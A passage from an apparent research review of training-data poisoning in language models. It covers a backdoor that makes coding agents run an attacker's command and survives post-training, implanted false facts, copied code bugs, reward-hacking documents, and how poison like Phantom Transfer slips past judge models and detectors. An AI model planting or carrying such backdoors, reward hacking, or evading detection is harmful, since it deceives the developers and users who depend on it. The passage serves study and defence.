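The poison taught the models to run an attacker's command whenever a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name. Such a path can occur naturally on that company's computers. The researchers measured how often the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the rate barely moved during post-training:

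| Stage of clean post-training | Requests on which the agent produced the command |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on sample conversations | 92.0% |
| Training on preferred answers | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards solved tasks | 92.7% |

The planted behaviour therefore outlasted post-training. The final rate was lower in the smaller models, at 51.9% for 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for 0.6 billion. On ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models never produced the command. Their general ability was also about the same as a clean model's. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

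Counting 32 attempts makes the rate look higher than what a user would meet on a single try. If each attempt had the same independent chance *p* of producing the command, the chance of at least one in 32 would be

1 − (1 − *p*)³²,

which reaches 92% when *p* is only about 7.6%. The true average per attempt could be higher, because some requests may produce the command far more often than others. For an agent that works all day on the same company's files, even 7.6% would soon be enough.

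A second variant used a string of rare characters as the cue and was much weaker, with a final rate of 10.5% at the same dose. The researchers also tested this variant at smaller doses, with one training run for each. The rate was 20.0% at a dose of 0.1% and 0.8% at 0.01%. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, the behaviour still appeared, but at a rate of only 1.4%.

Poisoned documents that stated the planted rule as a fact, in the style of manuals or forum answers, led to the 92.7% rate, but sample conversations in which an assistant followed the rule led to only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations taught a habit that clean conversations later overwrote, while the documents taught something more like a belief. If they are right, a false sentence in a programming tutorial may do more lasting harm than a faulty example. Python's `round(2.5)` gives 2, because the function rounds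 halves to the nearest even number, but many programmers expect 3. If many tutorials in a corpus gave the wrong answer, a model might learn to write code that rounds money incorrectly. The experiment did not test this, since its planted behaviour was always the same fixed command. The researchers name subtle flaws in generated code as an open question.

### Models trained on buggy code

Evidence on plain logic errors comes mostly from bugs that programmers made by accident. Code corpora contain many of these, partly because people copy projects and do not update the copies. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Jahanshahi and Mockus on The Stack v2, a large public code corpus. About 17% of its files were outdated copies, and about 17% of the newer versions were bug fixes. Roughly 3% of the files (0.17 × 0.17) therefore contain a bug that someone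 has already fixed elsewhere.

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) gave Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, and similar models the code that came just before known one-line bugs. The models produced the exact bug up to twice as often as the exact fix. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Zhang, Li and Liu (2025) found that models were about as likely to write buggy code as correct code in places where programmers had once made a mistake, and that 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the original bug.

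The models could have reproduced the bugs without having memorised them. Selecting code that comes before a bug means selecting code that led a human programmer into that mistake, and a model that writes what a typical programmer would write next could make the same mistake. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) includes a study that instead blames buggy programs in Codex's training data.

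Al-Kaswan's group tried to separate the two explanations by checking which version of each line was in the training data. They took 16,899 pairs of a one-line Java bug and its fix, and searched The Stack v2 for both. They found neither version for 67% of pairs, both for 13%, only the fix for 14% and only the bug for 7%. They then tested five models trained on all or part of this corpus. In one test, each model continued the program five times from the point just before the bug, and the researchers looked for exact matches.

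The models produced the bug more often than the fix in every group of pairs, including those in which neither version was in the corpus. They produced bugs most often when the corpus contained only the bug, and having only the fix in the corpus helped little. Both explanations therefore seem partly right, because models make many of these mistakes without having seen them in training and make more of them after training on them.

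A second test compared the probabilities that a model gave to the two lines. The figures here are for StarCoder2 with 7 billion parameters, and show how often the model found the fixed line easier to predict, as measured by perplexity:

| Version in the training corpus | Pairs in which the model favoured the fix |
|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% |
| Neither | 57% |
| Both | 51% |
| Only the bug | 44% |

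Training on the bug alone lowered the model's preference for the fix by 13 points compared with pairs it had not seen, and training on the fix alone raised it by 5. The paper reports that another model, Mellum, still favoured the fix by perplexity when only the bug was in the corpus, but this is probably a copying error. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so the two measures must agree on which version of each pair the model prefers, and by the geometric mean Mellum's preference for the fix fell from 64% to 47%.

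Al-Kaswan and colleagues give more weight to a different measure, the probability of the least likely token in each line. By that measure, StarCoder2 favoured the fix in 68–78% of pairs whatever its training data contained, and the researchers conclude that the model "knows" the right answer even when it writes the wrong one. But the highest figure is for pairs in which only the bug was in the corpus. Line length may explain this, since a longer line has more chances to contain an unlikely token, and the fix was more often the longer line in pairs where only the fix was in the corpus.

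The type of bug made a large difference. When the bug was a wrong number and only the fix had been in the corpus, Mellum favoured the fix in 87 pairs and the bug in 31. When only the bug had been in the corpus, it favoured the fix in 56 pairs and the bug in 102. When the bug was a wrong operator, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, the models favoured the fix whichever version had been in the corpus. For another type, which includes a forgotten "not", they tended to favour the bug even when only the fix had been in the corpus.

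This study used naturally occurring bugs, not planted ones, so other differences between the groups could affect the results. The bugs that were in the corpus without their fixes had lasted an average of 14,152 commits (saved changes to the project), compared with 4,735 when both the bug and its fix were absent. Bugs that survive that long may look especially natural to both programmers and models. The three sizes of StarCoder2, from 3 to 15 billion parameters, behaved much the same, so a modest increase in size did not solve the problem. None of these studies tested the far stronger coding models of late 2026.

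### How far security results apply to logic errors

No published experiment appears to have planted subtle logic errors in a model's training code, left the code's descriptions unchanged and measured how often the model repeats the errors. The fine-tuning tests on GPT-4o used obviously wrong code. Poison Fountain distributes faulty code, but its effect on models has not been measured. For now, the results on security flaws are a rough substitute.

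They show that a model can learn a bad way of doing a task from a small number of examples, that ordinary tests may miss it, and that some planted behaviour survives post-training. These findings should hold to some degree for logic errors, because training treats both kinds of fault alike, but there are good reasons to expect weaker effects.

A user's description of a program often rules out a logic error but rarely rules out a security flaw. If a user asks for free delivery on orders of €50 or more, code that tests for "more than 50" contradicts the request, and a capable model can work out the right condition from the wording. If a user asks for a program that sends an email without saying whether the connection should be encrypted, the model has to rely on what it learned in training.

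Logic errors also vary more than security flaws. Cotroneo's group could plant some flaws by changing a single function name or setting, and the same change works in many programs. The training examples that caused emergent misalignment covered thousands of different tasks but had insecure code in common. Off-by-one errors take a different form in each program, and Krestnikov's experiments with maths problems suggest that models learn varied errors much less readily than errors that follow one rule.

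Post-training may also remove more logic errors than security flaws. Many developers now reward a model when its code passes automatic tests. Code with a wrong boundary fails if a test covers that boundary, whereas insecure code passes as long as its output is right. But if the tests checked only orders of 5, 30 and 100 bottles, the faulty box function would earn the same reward as the correct one.

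The security results are probably a better guide to errors in rules that a request leaves unstated. Suppose a bank employee asks a model for a function that calculates the interest on a loan. Some loans count a year as 360 days and others as 365. On €100,000 at 5% for 90 days, the first gives

100,000 × 0.05 × 90 ÷ 360 = €1,250.00,

and the second gives €1,232.88. Both functions run without errors and both are correct for some loans. Unless the employee names the convention, the model has to choose one, and its choice will depend on which is more common in similar code. The difference between the two functions is also a single number, the type of bug for which the content of the corpus made one of the clearest differences in Al-Kaswan's study.

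## From a wrong fact to a wrong answer or decision

In most experiments so far, researchers ask a model about the altered fact itself or look for the planted flaw in code it writes. People usually want a model to do other things, such as write a briefing or choose between options, and the fact is only one step in that work. Tian and Rizoiu tested whether directly probing a model for a fact predicts how the model uses it. They used a guessing game about capital cities, then real Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires.

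### Guess the Capital

The researchers continued training finished models on short sentences about countries and their capitals. In the runs they describe in most detail, the text covered 43 countries. For 11 of them, it contained 465 true sentences about the capital and 1,000 that named a false one, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". A control model trained on the same text with 1,000 true sentences in place of the false ones. Neither text mentioned the game.

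A round about France goes as follows:

1. A program lays out eight city cards in random order: Paris, Berlin and six other capitals.
2. It puts seven questions to the model. Each names four of the eight cities and asks whether the capital of France is among them. The model gets no information about the cards or about the choice that depends on its answers.
3. For each question, the program compares the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the reply. It does the same for the four cities left out, so that a general leaning towards one of the words cancels out.
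4. A fixed rule picks the card whose expected answers best match the model's seven answers.

The rule is the same for every model, so two models can end up with different cards only if they answered differently. Any two cards differ on exactly four of the seven questions. The expected answers for three of the cards might be:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
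| Paris | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Berlin | no | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Madrid | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| A model's mixed answers | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

One wrong answer does not change the result, because the answers are still closer to the Paris pattern than to any other. Berlin ranks above Paris only if the model gives the Berlin answer to at least three of the four questions on which the two cities differ, or to two of them if the tie-break, based on the strength of each answer, favours Berlin.

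The model in the last row gave the Berlin answer to Q1 and Q2 and the Paris answer to Q5 and Q6. Its answers differ from the Paris answers on two questions, from the Berlin answers on two, and from the Madrid answers on two. A model with conflicting answers about two capitals can therefore end up with a third city that no training sentence linked to France.

The direct probe compares the two capitals' probabilities per token after each of five sentence openings.

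### False answers, mostly correct choices

After training on the false sentences, all eight models favoured the false capital on nearly every direct probe. In the game, they seldom chose it. The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs, with the truthfully trained control before each arrow and the falsely trained model after it:

| Model (billions of parameters) | False capital in direct probe | False capital in game | Correct capital in game |
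|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 100.0 | 6.9 → 21.3 | 56.5 → 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 100.0 | 1.6 → 5.6 | 88.7 → 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 97.2 | 1.8 → 4.9 | 91.4 → 87.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 96.4 | 2.4 → 6.8 | 84.7 → 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 99.4 | 1.1 → 2.8 | 95.8 → 88.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9) | 98.6 | 3.1 → 13.4 | 88.1 → 61.7 |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 99.6 | 0.3 → 2.7 | 99.4 → 96.1 |
| Kimi Linear (48) | 95.8 | 2.6 → 6.4 | 84.2 → 78.9 |

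Training on false information raised the share of false choices by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points and lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 26.4 points. The spread between runs was sometimes as large as the effect. For Qwen3.5, the share of false choices was 2.7%, plus or minus 3.4.

In seven of the eight models, accuracy fell by more than choices of the planted false capital rose, so some of the new wrong answers were other cities. Gemma's accuracy fell 26.4 points, but its choices of the planted capital rose only 10.3 points. Conflicting answers explain part of this gap. In the smallest model, accuracy dropped from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separate the true capital from the false one, and rose slightly on questions that group the two together. But in a separate run with fewer false sentences, Gemma got worse at both kinds of question, so training on false sentences seems to have damaged its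 yes-or-no answers about capitals more generally.

Most of the drop in the planted fact's influence on the smallest model comes when the task changes from naming a city to answering yes or no about a group. The model favoured the false capital 100% of the time when choosing between two cities and 94.5% when choosing among eight. On a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals, it gave the false capital's answer on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27–29% for truthfully trained models. Over seven questions, with the rule correcting slips, the false capital won on 21.3% of boards.

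Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) offer a possible reason in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They found that models use different sets of parameters for the same fact in different tasks, and that a fact learned in one task often does not appear in others during training. If so, thousands of sentences of the form "The capital of France is Berlin" mostly change the parameters the model uses to complete such sentences.

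The way a user asks can therefore determine whether the error does harm. Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned model which currency the capital of France uses. When it answered directly, it gave the euro. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote London, the false capital planted in that run, and then the pound sterling. Across 231 such questions about currencies and continents, naming the capital first led to the false city's currency or continent 63 times, compared with once when answering directly. The evidence is thin, because only four of the prompts passed all the researchers' checks, and all four came from one trained model. It still suggests that asking a model to work step by step could bring out an error that would not appear in a short answer.

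### Correct answers, changed choices

A model can also pass the probe and then choose wrongly. With 500 false sentences per country instead of 1,000, the two smallest models each favoured the true capital in 15 of 33 cases (11 countries in each of three runs). An auditor would clear those 15 cases, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the 0.5-billion-parameter model's choice moved from the true capital to the false one, and 12 of 18 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Two truthfully trained copies differed in this way on an average of only 3 boards for the smaller model and 1.5 for the larger.

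The probe records only which capital is more probable. For the cases that passed in the smaller model, the true capital's lead in log-probability per token fell from 18.4 after truthful training to 0.15 after false training, so it went from about 100 million times as probable per token as the false capital to 1.16 times. For the cases that failed, the lead fell from 16.4 to −0.30, which put the false capital ahead. The two groups had moved almost equally far, and they changed the model's choices about equally often.

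The size of the lead did not reliably predict the choices either. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.63 to +0.77, depending on the model, dose and run. Each correlation comes from just 11 countries, so noise could be hiding a real relationship.

A comparison of probabilities can also disagree with what the model writes. In a smaller test with one run per model, Llama named the false capital in 17 replies, and in 10 of them the true capital had the higher probability on the probe. The reverse never happened in any of the three models tested. Llama gave the false capital for 6 of 12 countries when asked for just the city, and for 11 when asked for a full sentence. A test that uses one wording and one scoring method can miss much of the damage.

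### When implanted claims carry over

In *Believe It or Not*, false claims influenced related tasks much more strongly. Researchers implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and measured "belief depth": whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, whether it keeps to the claim when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembles that for true statements. For the claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F, the tests included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last.

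The models usually used the false version unless the claim contradicted basic knowledge. They also mostly kept using it when told that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. A model trained to reason at length before answering switched between the false and true versions during its reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. The models were less consistent about absurd claims. For example, a model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could still identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text.

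The difference from the capital game probably comes largely from the training text. The documents about each fact totaled about 20 million tokens, while 1,000 of Tian and Rizoiu's sentences come to at most 60,000 tokens, since each was 8 to 20 tokens long and the model trained on it three times. The documents were also far more varied. They included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, whereas the sentences followed five patterns. To test variety separately, the researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had produced them. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased the model's use of the false fact in related tasks.

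Two poisoned corpora can therefore look equally harmful on a direct probe but differ widely in the decisions they affect. An error that has spread through articles, forum posts and textbooks may do more harm than the same sentence copied a thousand times. Scoring may also account for some of the gap, because the researchers left out answers that fitted neither version but counted every board in the game.

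A notice at the top of each document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false, weakened the model's belief only in absurd claims. A page that repeats a plausible falsehood at length may therefore teach it almost as well with a warning as without one.

Even a claim that passes such tests may not work as a genuine one would in later training. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before its tests run. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and when challenged. They then trained it on coding tasks where it could cheat.

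The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, although an instruction in the prompt that cheating was acceptable had done so in the same kind of training. Models trained on the documents scored 0.37–0.55 for general misalignment after learning to cheat, compared with 0.25–0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the instruction. But documents that linked reward hacking with an unrelated ethical stance did shape later behaviour as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that training on documents is better at adding a new association than at overriding an old one. The claim tested was about what is acceptable, so the result may not hold for a date or a drug dose.

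### The number and the story

The bushfire posts described 183 people facing legal action as arrested arsonists, which was wrong about both the number and what the police had done. The police had charged only 24 people over deliberately lit fires. According to AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021), another 53 had allegedly ignored a total fire ban, in one case to cook food in scrubland, and 47 had allegedly dropped a lit cigarette or match. CNN (2020) published the same breakdown at the time, so a corpus that includes the posts may well include accurate reports too.

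Tian and Rizoiu trained copies of one model on the misleading posts, corrected versions, or neutral text. The paper's appendix identifies the model as a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, though its main text names the newer Qwen3.5. The false passages made up 1.76% of the 256,000 training tokens. All the copies also trained on accurate passages about the other offences, including the statement that 183 people had faced legal action.

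The researchers then gave each copy 12 prompts about the fires, such as a request for a short news brief. Ten of the prompts did not mention arson. Over three training runs, claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from the models trained on the posts, compared with 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave 183 as the number of arrests. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

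To find out which part of the posts taught the story, the researchers wrote new passages that changed the number and the wording separately. There were 12 answers for each version:

| The training passages described | Answers that claimed arson arrests | Answers that gave 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged (true) | 0 | 0 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 people charged | 0 | 5 |
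| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 | 5 |
| Neutral text | 0 | 0 |

The models learned the number and the relationship separately. They learned the false story from the word "arrests" even when the number beside it was correct, and they did not learn it from the inflated number. Models trained on the "arrests" wording never described the 24 people as charged, while those trained on the "charged" wording did so in at least half of their answers. A fact-checker who compares only the figures would find no error in the second row. The wording had a similar but weaker effect on the earlier 12 questions, with 14 to 16 false answers out of 36.

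With more training, the models trained on the original posts repeated the false number less often, but their answers still led to wrong outcomes. Early in training, they answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies about how many people the police had charged with deliberately lighting fires. By the end they did so in only 3, and most of the others had changed to 133. The researchers checked each reply against two cut-offs, 50 and 100, as an organisation might if it acted only above a certain number. The true figure of 24 is below both. Wrong outcomes rose from 78 to 86 out of 96, because 133 is above both cut-offs, as 183 is.

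The false posts don't account for all of these errors. Models trained on neutral text also got 68 of 96 outcomes wrong, often by answering 133 without having seen the posts. Models trained on the corrected posts got 48 wrong, and no model in any group ended up answering 24. The false posts clearly increased the errors, but the model's knowledge of the subject was too limited for a good test of what a correct decision looks like. The study covers only one family of claims, with three runs per condition, and it found no consistent effect on the advice in the models' answers.

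Giving the model the facts in the prompt helped. When the question explained the difference between the police categories, none of the 12 answers from the models trained on the posts claimed arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges.

### Correction by further training

Tian and Rizoiu found no sign that further training on clean text removed false facts when that text left out the affected countries. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, replies to 121 of 165 prompts began with the false capital before this training, and 146 did afterwards.

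Training on true statements about those countries restored the direct answers, but its effect on the game depended on how the poisoning had been done. In the harsher version, the researchers had replaced every true statement about 11 countries with a false one. After correction, the models favoured the true capital on 96.4–100% of direct comparisons, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Clean models given the same correction scored 88.4%.

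The researchers describe this as a failure to restore the decisions, but their appendix suggests that the correction ruined them, not the poisoning. Before the correction, the poisoned models still scored 81.1–93.5% in the game.

To check that extra training alone was not responsible, the researchers gave other copies the same amount of training on text that left out the 11 countries. They call this replay, and compared the game accuracies as follows:

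(correction − replay, poisoned models) − (correction − replay, clean models)

The result was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs, so the correction did much more harm to previously poisoned models. These models had lost the ability to answer the yes-or-no questions, and replied "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. They had not gone back to the false capitals, which they chose on only 25 of 825 boards. Tian and Rizoiu do not identify what caused the loss.

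In the milder version, the researchers added the false sentences beside the true ones. This is closer to a real corpus, which rarely loses every true statement of a fact. After correction, the models scored 98.8% on the direct comparisons, and their accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. The corrected models were sometimes better and sometimes worse than clean models. The false capitals still affected them, since the true capital's typical lead in log-probability was 4.5–5.1, compared with 12.9–16.8 in corrected clean models. When told to use the false capital, the corrected poisoned models chose it on 125 of 165 boards and the clean ones on 72.

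The fall to 10.8% rests on three runs of one small model, tested on capital cities. The researchers started with nine combinations of model and subject, such as Llama and atomic numbers, but excluded six because the models played the game too badly even before poisoning. In two of the other three, correction also made some of the clean models bad at the game. Further training can break a model even if the text contains nothing false. In another test, a Llama model trained only on true sentences replied to all 768 questions that asked for a choice between A and B by repeating a passage from its training text.

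Correction can work better when a program can check the answers. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to school maths problems, varying the share that contained errors. Accuracy was 43.6% when every solution was correct and 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer, and accuracy rose to about 60% whatever the share of corrupted solutions had been. Trial and error can lead a model to a working method for a sum but not to the capital of France, and a developer could only reward the right capital after finding out which facts were wrong.

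### Why broad exams miss the error

Poisoned medical models did as well as clean ones on licensing questions, and altered facts about companies barely lowered general exam scores. The main reason is that almost none of the questions involve the altered fact. Tian and Rizoiu counted the relevant questions in MMLU after training a 9-billion-parameter model on text that put the spleen on the right side instead of the left. Six of the exam's 14,042 questions mention the spleen, and two of those ask where it is. Getting all six wrong would lower the score by 6 ÷ 14,042, or about 0.04 percentage points.

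The poisoned model got both location questions right, but it favoured the mirrored answer on all 12 probes written to test for the error. As with the capitals, the result depended on how the question was worded, so an exam with questions about the altered fact can still fail to reveal the error.

Such small effects are also hard to notice beside much larger ones. When the researchers repeated the truthful training on capitals from three random starting points, the MMLU scores ranged from 61.1% to 73.3%. The matched controls showed that further training itself caused most of the drop in score, and a developer could easily dismiss the small remainder.

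A matched control can reveal damage from false text, as well as show that an apparent drop has another cause. When the prompt included five sample questions with answers, the original model scored 72.07% and the model trained on false capitals scored 72.08%. The control trained on true text rose to 73.24%, so the false text left the score 1.16 points lower than true text did. The researchers ran this version with sample questions after seeing the earlier results, and it covers one pair of models.

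Some experiments have found wider damage. Churina and colleagues report that scores on the common-sense test HellaSwag fell much further after false training than after the same training on unpoisoned text, while scores for truthfulness and harmlessness hardly changed. HellaSwag scores dropped even when only 10% of the text was false, yet the largest model's score on formal logic rose. It is unclear why a few dozen wrong facts would lower one score and raise the other. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained on a single false fact kept their scores on MMLU and on science and maths tests, but lost much of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as Hogwarts or a made-up river. Standard exams would not show this loss, though the extra training itself may explain part of it, because the comparison is with the original model.

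## Detecting and repairing the damage

Broad exams rarely include the altered fact, so a developer has to look for a quiet error more directly, in the source of a document, the training dataset, the finished model, and the answers users receive. Researchers designed most of the checks for cruder attacks or for backdoors, and a plausible error can pass each of them for a different reason.

### Records of where text came from

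The main official advice on data sources is *AI Data Security* (2025), written by the US National Security Agency with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise developers to keep a provenance record, a log of where each piece of data came from and every later change to it. Whoever changes the data should cryptographically sign the new version, and nobody should be able to delete old log entries unnoticed. The agencies also advise developers to compare each downloaded file with its published hash, discard files that don't match, and stop a training run if the database fails its certificate check.

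These measures show whether a file has changed since it was recorded, but not whether it was right then. If a guide wrongly attributed the lease rule to IFRS 15 when a curator signed it, the guide will still pass every later check. The agencies acknowledge that content credentials, which are signed labels attached to media files, have the same limit and can't show on their own whether the content is true.

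Provenance records are more useful after someone has found an error. If a developer learns that a conversion program misread decimal points in scanned tables, they can use a record of which program processed each document to find every affected file, including those in which nobody has noticed a mistake.

The agencies advise developers to use only Wikipedia snapshots that a trusted party has verified. They also suggest that Wikipedia randomise the order in which it copies articles. Like Carlini and colleagues, they want reviewers to have time to check edits before a snapshot comes out, but concede that subtle edits could still get through.

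Pages from a general web crawl have no trusted curator and no approved original to compute a hash from. The agencies therefore suggest accepting an item, such as an image with its caption, only if it appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker who controls a few sites. But if the rule were applied to facts, it would accept a wrong definition of dysgeusia that ten health sites had copied from each other, and reject a correct one found only on a single specialist page. Topics that few sites cover, where errors do the most harm, would lose more correct text than any others.

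### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this advice law for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to document how they collected their data and where it came from. The training data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for its purpose. This covers accidental mistakes, such as a mistranslated term, as well as attacks. But a developer could probably argue that it met this standard even if its data contained an error that no available tool detects.

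Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and resolve attacks that manipulate the training data, which it calls data poisoning. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) concludes that the requirements of this article and Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, amount to resilience against disruptions of performance. Quiet errors cause little disruption in what developers usually measure. Alber's poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on medical exams, so a developer who relied on such scores could report no disruption.

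Articles 10 and 15 also don't cover many of the systems discussed so far. A general chatbot that answers an accountant's question about inventory isn't normally a high-risk system, and neither is a tool that suggests code. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended the Act to simplify its implementation, so older summaries of its deadlines and paperwork may be out of date.

### Detectors for poisoned code

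The next chance to catch an error is in the dataset, before training. Improta tested three detectors on the attack that replaces safe code with vulnerable code but leaves the description unchanged. Up to 20% of the 1,200 training examples were poisoned.

Two of the detectors look for statistical anomalies inside a model already trained on the suspect data. Spectral signature analysis represents each example as a vector from the model, finds the directions in which the vectors vary most, and flags the examples that lie furthest along them. Activation clustering divides the vectors into two groups and treats one as suspect. The third detector, Semgrep, is a static analyser that checks code against a list of known unsafe patterns without running it.

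A detector's recall is the share of poisoned examples that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged examples that really are poisoned. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Spectral signatures reached an F1 of at most 0.34, when 20% of the data was poisoned, and activation clustering reached at most 0.40. On a training set with no poison, spectral signatures wrongly flagged 10% of the examples, and activation clustering flagged between 1% and 61%, depending on the model and the settings. Deleting everything activation clustering flagged could therefore remove more than half of a clean dataset.

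Improta's explanation is that both methods need the poison to stand out from clean data. A trigger makes it stand out because the same odd phrase appears in every poisoned example. Here the poisoned examples had ordinary descriptions, and their code was ordinary except for the flaw.

Semgrep did better because it looks for the flaw itself:

| Poisoned examples out of 1,200 | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged | Precision | Recall |
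|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 91 | – | – |
| 60 | 35 | 80 | 30% | 58% |
| 120 | 73 | 62 | 54% | 61% |
| 240 | 149 | 38 | 80% | 62% |

As the dose increases, recall hardly changes, and precision rises mainly because there is more poison to find. False alarms also fall, probably because the poison replaced safe code for security-sensitive tasks, the clean code most likely to look flawed. At a dose of 3%, close to the one that worked in the original attack, the same rates would give about 22 correct flags and 85 false ones, a precision of 20%.

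Semgrep would be little use against plain logic errors such as the extra box, since the same line is correct in other programs.

### Tests and stronger judges

Running the code is a better way to find the extra box. The tester doesn't need to know the right formula, only that the boxes must hold all the bottles and that one box fewer must not. For 24 bottles, the faulty function gives three boxes, but two would do, so the check fails. If the tester tries random order sizes, each has a one in twelve chance of exposing the error, and the chance that at least one of *k* orders does so is

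1 − (11/12)ᵏ.

This is 23% for three orders, 58% for ten and 90% for 27. Running the tests takes almost no compute, but someone has to write down what each function should do, and many files in a corpus won't run without the rest of their project. No published experiment appears to have measured how many planted logic errors such tests would remove from training data. Such tests would miss most security flaws.

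A strong language model can check code without running it, and newer models are much better at this. For a 2026 paper on scanning code models, Yan and colleagues built a set of 300 vulnerable programs covering 15 types of flaw. They had GPT-4 disguise half of them so that static analysers would miss the flaw, and the other half so that GPT-4 itself would miss it. On the second half, GPT-4 found 12.0% of the flaws, GPT-5 mini found 94.7% and GPT-5.4 found 88.7%. When told which flaw to look for, they found 22.7%, 98.0% and 100%, respectively.

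But every program in the set was vulnerable, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100%. The advantage also may not last, because the researchers had GPT-5 disguise a flaw so that GPT-5 itself would miss it, much as they had done with GPT-4.

### Poison without a false sentence

A strong judge model is least effective when no single document contains anything wrong. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a "teacher" model to love a target such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, then had it write short answers to ordinary requests, such as converting a temperature. They removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the target, and any that GPT-5.1-mini, which had been told how the attack worked, rated as even slightly favourable to the target. Other models fine-tuned on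 the remaining answers still picked up the preference.

The researchers tried eleven defences on the data. To measure how much of the poisoning's effect remained, they asked each trained model 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4.1 mini's answers that named the target. Models trained on clean data scored close to zero.

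| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing 10% of the data at random | 66 | 78 | 59 | 36 |
| A strong model that knows the attack and target | 46 | 68 | 55 | 32 |
| Rewriting every answer with another model | 32 | 24 | 22 | 52 |
| A classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34 | 56 | 0 | 36 |

The strong judge flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned answers, partly because the attackers had already used the same model, with much the same information, to remove whatever it could detect. The judge worked well on ordinary poison, removing every example of a backdoor with an odd trigger word. Draganov and colleagues describe the reductions from judging and rewriting as marginal, which understates some of their results. Rewriting, for example, cut the preference for Reagan by more than two thirds.

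Some of the answers that the judge removed suggest how the data might pass on the preference. One answer in the pro-British data, a list of things people forget for a party, included "bin liners" where an American would write "trash bags". Draganov and colleagues suspect that models share associations between such patterns of wording and the target, but they haven't identified which patterns matter.

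The attack works only if a large share of the data is poisoned. A set with 2,000 poisoned answers and 3,000 clean ones worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, so the percentage of poisoned answers mattered, not the number. In the main experiments, every answer was poisoned. The obvious risk is therefore to developers who fine-tune on answers from someone else's model.

The experiments in *Phantom Transfer* planted preferences rather than false facts, so they don't show that wrong facts can hide as well as preferences can. A model normally learns a false founding year for Nvidia only if that year appears in the text, where a checker with the right year can find it. Still, *Phantom Transfer* is a reason to distrust any claim that a dataset is clean because a strong model has read it.

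### Scanning a finished model

Someone who downloads a model, or pays to use one, usually can't inspect its training data. Yan and colleagues designed their scanner, CodeScan, for this situation. It is a black-box scanner, which means that it needs only the model's output. The user names the types of flaw to look for and supplies about 20 unfinished programs for each. CodeScan then works as follows:

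1. It adds one token to the end of every unfinished program and lets the model continue.
2. It compares the structure of the continuations, ignoring details such as variable names.
3. If most of them share a structure, GPT-5 mini checks whether that code contains the flaw.
4. If it does, CodeScan reports the model as poisoned. Otherwise it repeats the process with the next token in the vocabulary.

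The scan works without a trigger because a poisoned model that has written the first token of the planted code will usually write the rest. The scan therefore covers quiet poisoning as well as backdoors.

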